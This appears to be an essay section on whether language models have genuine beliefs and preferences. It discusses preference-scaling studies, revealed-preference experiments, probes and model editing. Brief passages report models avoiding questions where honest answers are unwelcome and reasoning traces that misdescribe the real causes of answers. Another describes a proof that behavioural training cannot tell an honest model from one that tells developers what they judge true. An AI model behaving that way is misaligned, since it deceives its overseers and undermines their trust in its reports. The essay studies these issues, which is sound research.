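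A more interesting sceptical view is that the model is playing a part. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* summarises Shanahan's version, in which a model is like an actor improvising. Its usual character is a friendly helper, but at each point in a conversation it has many characters available, and each reply comes from one of them. The standard illustration is a game of Twenty Questions. The model says it has thought of an object, answers "yes" or "no" for a while, and finally says the object was a hedgehog. If the last step is run again, it may say "a mole", which fits the same answers equally well. So it had not been thinking of a hedgehog, although it had behaved as if it had something in mind.

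That is good evidence against one particular mental state, but it doesn't generalise far, because a model that can make private notes before it answers could write "hedgehog" at the start and stick to it.

Comparing a language model to an actor raises a harder problem for behavioural definitions, because it is unclear whose behaviour should count. We know that an actor playing Hamlet doesn't want revenge on his uncle because he goes home afterwards and behaves differently. A model is always playing some character, but it will switch to another if a user asks, so no single character accounts for everything it is disposed to do. Chalmers suggests that we talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory. On this view, the relevant dispositions are the ones the system has within that conversation, and a new conversation can involve a different entity with its own beliefs.

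Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss puppets, which are a better comparison for the sceptic. A skilful puppeteer could make a marionette behave as if it had all sorts of beliefs. They answer that every movement the marionette makes is explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about it, and that nothing controlled in this way has beliefs of its own. They would say the same about characters in a novel. But to use this against language models, a sceptic has to say who the puppeteer is. Neither the user nor the developers think up the model's sentences. If the puppeteer is the model itself, the model has thoughts about what its character says, which is more than most sceptics want to grant.

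### Turning choices into a scale

If stable dispositions matter, we can test for them. A common method is to offer a model two options, make it pick one, and repeat this for many pairs. The researchers then look for a single list of scores that would account for all the choices. In the Bradley–Terry method, each option has a positive score *s*, and

chance of choosing *x* over *y* = *s*(*x*) / (*s*(*x*) + *s*(*y*)).

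Suppose a model is offered two tasks at a time from a set of three: explaining a concept, writing a metaphor and sorting a list. It picks explaining over the metaphor in 67 trials out of 100, and the metaphor over sorting in 75 out of 100. Scores of 6 for explaining, 3 for the metaphor and 1 for sorting fit these results, since 6/(6+3) is 67 per cent and 3/(3+1) is 75 per cent. Only the ratios between scores matter, so these two results are enough to determine them. If the scores are right, the model will pick explaining over sorting 6/7 of the time, or in about 86 trials out of 100.

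If that happens, a single scale accounts for three results. If the model instead picks sorting over explaining in 60 trials, no set of scores will fit the results, because its preferences are circular.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a similar formula in which an option's score varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, with average μ and variance σ²:

chance of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))].

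Φ converts the gap between two averages into a probability. The probability is 50 per cent when the averages are equal and 84 per cent when the gap equals the square root it is divided by.

The team asked 23 models which they would prefer in pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. For the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their chances. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-scoring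 option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have developed value systems. Their results do rule out random answers. But nearly all of the results concern what models say when asked, and Ryle would expect someone who wanted a parrot to do many things besides answer questions.

### What models say when they can decline to choose

The most alarming result was that OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model about the same countries. It ranked some nationalities above others when all four possible answers favoured one country or the other, but when they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it gave that answer for every pair.

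Part of the explanation may lie in the way Mazeika and colleagues calculated the exchange rate. For each country, they fitted the curve

value of saving *N* lives = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Suppose GPT-4o's answers hardly depend on how many people it would save, so that going from one life to ten adds only 0.2 to the value. Then if Japan's *b* is 0.2 higher than America's, one Japanese life is calculated to be worth ten American lives. A slight tendency to name Japan when forced to choose would look like an abhorrent view of whose lives matter. Whether this happened depends on how much the number of lives affected GPT-4o's choices, but a ratio of ten to one doesn't by itself indicate a strong preference.

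Khan and colleagues found that other small changes also affect models' responses. When they reversed the order of the possible answers to survey questions, or asked for a number instead of words, the answers of the five models they tested often shifted by more than the typical difference between people of different countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters, and some of their ratings changed when the team asked them to give reasons first, or told them to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

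Mazeika and colleagues attribute some effects of order to indifference. When asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o picks whichever is labelled "A". If the sum is $10,000, it picks the money in either position, and if the sum is $1,000, it picks the car. So always picking "A" seems to be how it expresses indifference when it has to choose. The team asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which made the scales fit much better. This is sensible, and a behaviourist should welcome it, since it identifies indifference by a wider pattern of behaviour. But indifference doesn't explain why a career coach and a hiring manager should prefer different letters.

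In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the ranking implied by their decisions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflict. When the models could say "it depends" about the values but had to decide the dilemmas, the two rankings agreed much better than when the models had to choose in both cases. For one large model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the models could also say "it depends" about the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. These models made too few choices to produce a ranking, so the low correlation need not mean that they acted against their values.

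### Making models do what they choose

Deciding what to do in an imaginary dilemma isn't quite the same as acting. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their decisions in concrete cases, and treats the decisions as the models' revealed preferences, economists' term for what people's choices show they want. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that telling a model it controls a runaway trolley gives it nothing real to choose. In their own experiments, 20 models had to choose a task and then start doing it.

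In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the two kinds of task needed equally long answers, and this difference was greater in more capable models. In another experiment, 20 models chose between questions to answer, and all of them avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

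When choosing between questions, more capable models also showed circular preferences less often, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The evidence is weaker for tasks taken from people's jobs, where this trend mostly disappeared once the team excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position.

If models want these things in anything like the way people do, they should work to get them. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by offering outcomes the models prefer, but the offers had no reliable effect.

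Researchers have run similar tests of belief. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and also for a decision, then tested whether a nearly rational agent who believed the stated probabilities could have made those decisions. The test doesn't require knowing what the model wants, because some combinations of probabilities and decisions make no sense whatever it wants. Suppose a doctor treats a patient she thinks has a 30 per cent chance of having a disease, but sends home a similar patient she thinks has a 40 per cent chance. No view about the harms and benefits of treatment would explain both decisions. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions revealed some information that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior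 in Language Models* (2026) concludes that, in the settings it tested, "belief" is a useful idea for predicting what highly capable models do.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities recent models give within one conversation generally obey the basic rules of probability, but that the models don't revise them accurately as evidence comes in. Letting the models reason before answering helped a great deal. People are also bad at revising their beliefs, so this is a poor reason to deny that models have beliefs.

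What these results show depends on whether mental words stand for patterns of behaviour or for the states that cause them.

| Result | If the word names a pattern of behaviour | If it names a state with a certain causal role |
|---|---|---|
| Few circular preferences (Mazeika and colleagues) | The model prefers some outcomes to others, at least in what it says | One state may lie behind all the answers, or many separate habits may |
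| "No preference" between countries (Khan and colleagues) | It has no preference, only a tendency to lean when forced | Whatever tips the forced answer may do nothing else, which would make it a poor candidate for a want |
| Choosing to do less sorting (Wang and colleagues) | It wants to do less sorting | Unclear until someone shows that the same state affects other behaviour |
| Preferred outcomes don't improve work (Zhou and Ackerman) | Its preferences show up in fewer situations than a person's would | Some evidence against a want, since wants usually make people try harder |
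| Decisions nearly fit stated probabilities (Yamin and colleagues) | It believes roughly what it says | What we would expect if one state causes both, though two states could match |

### Measuring belief from the inside

The right-hand column requires information about a system's internal workings. Lewis imagined having all the physical facts about a man called Karl and working out from them what Karl believes and wants. Nobody has all these facts about a person, but developers can read every number in a language model. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a system that would turn those numbers into a running list of the model's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might list its goal of winning, its 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and its new goal of making that move.

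Chalmers assesses the existing methods by two standards, *information* and *use*. An inner state meets the first if it varies with the thing it is supposed to represent, and the second if it affects the system's behaviour in a way that suits that thing. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds that the state must be able to misrepresent. Chalmers regards this as a test for theories of representation, not as part of what gives a state its content.

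A study by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) meets both of Chalmers's standards. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a probe, a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from the network's activity. The probe could detect whether a particular square held a black piece. When the team changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such networks only continue sequences without keeping track of anything.

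Researchers located activity that helped a language model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered the model so that it said "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who came to believe that the tower had moved to Rome would give the same advice and also name the tower, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

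Researchers also need to know the right answers before they can train a probe, which is easy for a board game but difficult for most of what people want to ask a model about. Chalmers adds that it isn't obvious how to extend the method from beliefs to goals. Mazeika and colleagues did train probes that predicted a model's preference scores from its inner activity, and these worked better in larger models. That meets the standard of information, but to meet the standard of use they would also have to show that changing the activity changes the model's choices.

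The reasoning that some models write out before they answer often misdescribes why they gave the answer, so it is not a reliable log. Behaviour still matters when we can measure a model's inner activity, as the title of *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* indicates. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues were justified in calling a pattern of activity a representation of a white piece partly because of the moves that followed.

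Behaviour has its own limits as evidence. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no method of training by feedback on behaviour alone can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is always right. They imagine training a model to answer questions about the weather, where the developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall against measurements, but not its answers about sunshine. One model might learn to be honest and report its best guess about everything, while another might learn to say whatever the developers would judge to be true. The two could give the same answers throughout training.

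Someone who defines belief by dispositions needn't give up the definition because of this. The two models would answer differently in some situation that never came up in training, so their dispositions differ. Carnap's match was likewise insoluble although nobody ever put it in water. But the developers can't tell which model they have only from the answers it has already given.

### Feelings, and whether the preferences are real

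Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. So when they call their models "tedium-averse" and "leisure"-seeking, they are describing what the models tend to choose. Their experiments didn't measure whether sorting words bores a language model.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a theory on which pleasure consists in representing that more of one's desires are being satisfied. If that is right, a language agent with suitable representations could have pleasure. On theories that treat pleasure as a distinctive feeling, they think language agents probably have none. Coelho can infer feelings from behaviour because he defines them by behaviour and defends that definition. Anyone who uses his argument to infer feelings from a study of which tasks models choose must also accept his definition.

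People make the opposite mistake when they say that a model's preferences aren't real because researchers defined them by a test. Chemists once identified acids with litmus, and the acids were real. If a model regularly chooses the shorter list and then sorts it, it really does have that tendency. Denying that it *wants* to do less sorting takes a further argument, perhaps that the tendency disappears when someone rewords the question, that nothing inside the model plays the role that wants play in people, or that wanting requires consciousness. Calling the tendency a "quasi-desire" is not such an argument, because Chalmers introduced the prefix to leave open whether the desires are genuine.
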